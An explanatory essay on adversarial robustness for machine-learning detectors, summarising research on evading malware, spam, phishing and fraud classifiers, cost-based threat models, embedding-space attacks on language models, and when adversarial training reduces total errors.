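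Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on an Android malware detector that adds parts of harmless apps to malicious ones without changing what the malicious apps do. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and tested two versions of the detector. The hardened version spread its decision over more features, so that an attacker would have to change more of them. The attack produced an undetected version of every malicious app for which their software ran without an error, usually within minutes. It had to add more features to defeat the hardened detector, but a program added them automatically.

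The hardened detector was also worse at catching unaltered malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the standard detector caught 5,330 and the hardened one caught 4,108. The standard detector therefore missed 10% and the hardened one missed 31%.

This attack assumes complete knowledge of the detector and uses gradients to choose what to add, so it shows what a capable attacker could do but is weak evidence of common practice. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that attacks on the programs themselves represent the threat accurately and that defences should start from them. Transport-based training is also harder to apply here because its gradient search relies on small changes to the input, and an app either requests a permission or does not. Researchers have tested this training mainly on images and control tasks, where small changes are possible.

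### Time, queries and expertise

For an attacker on a large platform, altering an image may be a small part of the work. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for abnormal behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth classifies the content. Attackers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them. Changing the pixels helps only against the fourth layer, and repeated queries to find the right change may trigger the first.

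These layers do limit an attacker's images as a group, because each fake account takes effort to obtain and can post only so much before the platform notices. Like money and working time, these limits have no fixed relation to pixel distance.

Even queries can be a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing how they looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The organisers ranked them by the number of queries they made: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. The team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12, while the top two teams finished on day 42. Those two had waited to see how others did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in work. The team with 9,982 queries had automated its attack, which probably took little human effort.

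Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to include the attacker's costs and benefits, including human time. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed from leading security conferences, 27% did not mention economics. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example. That cost arises mostly before the first attack and hardly depends on how far the attacker moves each input.

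### Fraud priced in dollars

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure an attacker's changes to data in monetary terms. Early research on attacks against machine learning also used attackers' costs. According to Kireev and colleagues, the field largely replaced these with mathematical distances, including the Wasserstein distance of Wong and colleagues, after the discovery of adversarial images. It is unclear what would count as an imperceptible change in a table of payments or loan applications. Anyone would notice a payment changed from $200 to $2,000, but a fraudster cares only whether the detector accepts it.

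Their first threat model gives the attacker a spending limit ε for each example:

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here c is the cost of turning the original record x into x′, found by adding up the prices of the individual changes. The prices need not be symmetric, so raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The second threat model compares the cost with the gain g(x) from a successful attack and requires a profit of at least τ:

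g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

An attacker who wants a $50 profit can spend up to $150 to get a $200 payment, but only up to $10 to get a $60 payment.

Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three features in their fraud dataset. They price a different device type at $0.10, a different email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20. Each feature enters the model as a list with a 1 for the current category and a 0 for every other. Changing one feature turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the l_2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. Changing two features alters four entries, so the distance is 2. The table compares two attacks, assuming that both fool the detector and that the attacker gains the full payment.

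| Attack | l_2 distance | Cost | Profit on a $15 payment | Profit on a $200 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the card type | 1.41 | $20.00 | −$5.00 | $180.00 |
| Change the device type and email domain | 2.00 | $0.30 | $14.70 | $199.70 |

An l_2 ball of radius 1.5 contains the $20 attack but not the 30-cent combination, so training inside it would prepare the model only for the $20 attack. An attacker with a $10 budget could afford only the combination.

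Credit scores show a similar mismatch between distance and cost. For the loan dataset, Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker pays $10,000 each time they halve the gap between a score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large.

The cost c(x, x′) is already a transport cost in the sense used by Sinha and colleagues. A shared budget makes more sense when the unit is dollars than it does for pixels, because money saved on one payment can be spent on another. Suppose a fraudster can spend an average of $1 on each of 100 payments. Changing the device type and email domain on all of them costs $30, which leaves $70 for three new cards.

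The penalty parameter γ also has a natural value here, γ = 1, if the loss is the payment amount when the detector misses the fraud and zero otherwise. The robust surrogate loss is then the largest value of the gain minus the cost, which is the attacker's best possible profit. But WRM's guarantee does not apply, because this loss jumps when the detector's decision changes, and a sum of dollar prices lacks the curvature that the convergence proof requires.

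To find attacks, Kireev and colleagues start from the original record and repeatedly change the feature that most raises the model's score for the wrong answer per dollar spent. On a neural network designed for tables, these attacks cost only 3% more on average than the cheapest possible ones. With a $10 budget, the method fooled the fraud detector on 45% of the records it had classified correctly, averaged over three types of model. With a $30 budget, it did so on 57%. A new card costs more than $10, so each attack within the $10 budget cost at most 30 cents. Successful attacks on the neural network made an average profit of $125.

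Kireev and colleagues then used adversarial training with either a fixed spending limit or a limit that depended on the attacker's gain. They allowed fractional changes to categorical features so that they could use PGD. The fixed limit worked on the fraud data when the developer estimated the attacker's budget well. On the loan data, it gave little protection against attackers who wanted a profit, and at one setting it increased their profit. Training with the gain-based limit protected better against these attackers at the same accuracy. It also helped against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the attacker's aim is unknown.

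A developer can also remove the features that attackers can change. On a dataset of Twitter accounts, this lowered bot detection accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, leaving almost nothing for adversarial training to improve. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the fraud data and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan data, so a defence that keeps the features could be worthwhile there.

The prices are the weakest part of this approach. Kireev and colleagues based some of them on illegal online markets and made up others as examples. They point out that the developer needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attack when it is cheap also resists it at a higher price. But a new tool could lower the price below that bound, and the developer might not find out until after the fraud.

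### Word embeddings and actual text

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers can alter these numbers by gradient ascent within a norm limit, as they do with pixels, but an attacker normally has to send text. In the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues, the text is the problem space and the embeddings are the feature space. The text attack in their survey replaces characters or words with similar ones, and people judge whether the result is plausible.

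Most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to any word, so training in an embedding ball covers many changes that nobody can type. The ball may also exclude changes that people do make. Inserting a word at the start of a sentence moves every later word by one position. This can be a large change under a norm that compares sentences position by position, much as shifting a photograph is under an l_p norm. The insertion could be small under a transport cost that moves mass between words, but if that cost ignored word order, the distance between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would be zero.

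A model that answers correctly throughout an embedding ball is correct on every text whose embeddings lie inside it. This guarantee does not cover paraphrases or added paragraphs whose embeddings fall outside the ball. Training on embeddings might still help with such changes, but only tests on text can show whether it does.

### Transport budgets as worst-case tests

Supporters of broad threat models can accept this evidence and still defend those models. Attackers use simple tricks today because they work, and may turn to better methods once companies block them. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves consider it appropriate for researchers to study attackers who have perfect knowledge and can break any system. Carlini and colleagues defended l_p balls on the grounds that a precise definition makes progress measurable, and the same argument applies to transport budgets.

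A theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues partly supports this reply. Suppose the permitted changes in feature space include every change that real programs can make to the features. If none of the permitted changes fools a detector, then no real program can fool it either. A developer who proves robustness over such a set does not need to predict the attacker's method.

That condition is hard to meet with a transport ball. The phishing pages with new logos, the line across a digit and the app with added code can all lie outside a ball of ordinary size. A larger ball could contain them, but for images it would probably also contain pictures of other objects. So high accuracy inside a smaller ball does not show that a system is secure. Low accuracy is more informative, though the developer still has to check whether a real input could cause the same errors.

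In a separate note in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, coauthor Ian Goodfellow gives a better argument for such tests. An attacker does not sample errors at random, so the number of errors matters less than how easily someone can find and repeat them. Gradient attacks expose errors that are easy to find and repeat. Goodfellow also regards work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help security. However, Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best solutions for l_p balls had not carried over to other threat models by 2018, and the results on unforeseen attacks in an earlier section fit that observation.

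Using a worst-case test to study a model has few drawbacks, but training on it can lower accuracy for everyone. Whether that training is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. If a defence adds a points of error on ordinary inputs and removes b points on attacked ones, it reduces total errors only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds a/(a + b). Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation of this kind, in which a particular defence is better than no defence only if attackers who use the assumed threat model are present at least 7.1% of the time.

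For the transport-trained CIFAR-10 model of Hu and colleagues, a is 10.4 points. The model kept 52% accuracy under their attack at a scaled radius of 100, so b is at most 52 points, even if the ordinary model gets every image wrong. The defence would therefore reduce errors only if at least one image in six came from an attacker using this kind of perturbation. If an error under attack did ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about one in fifty.
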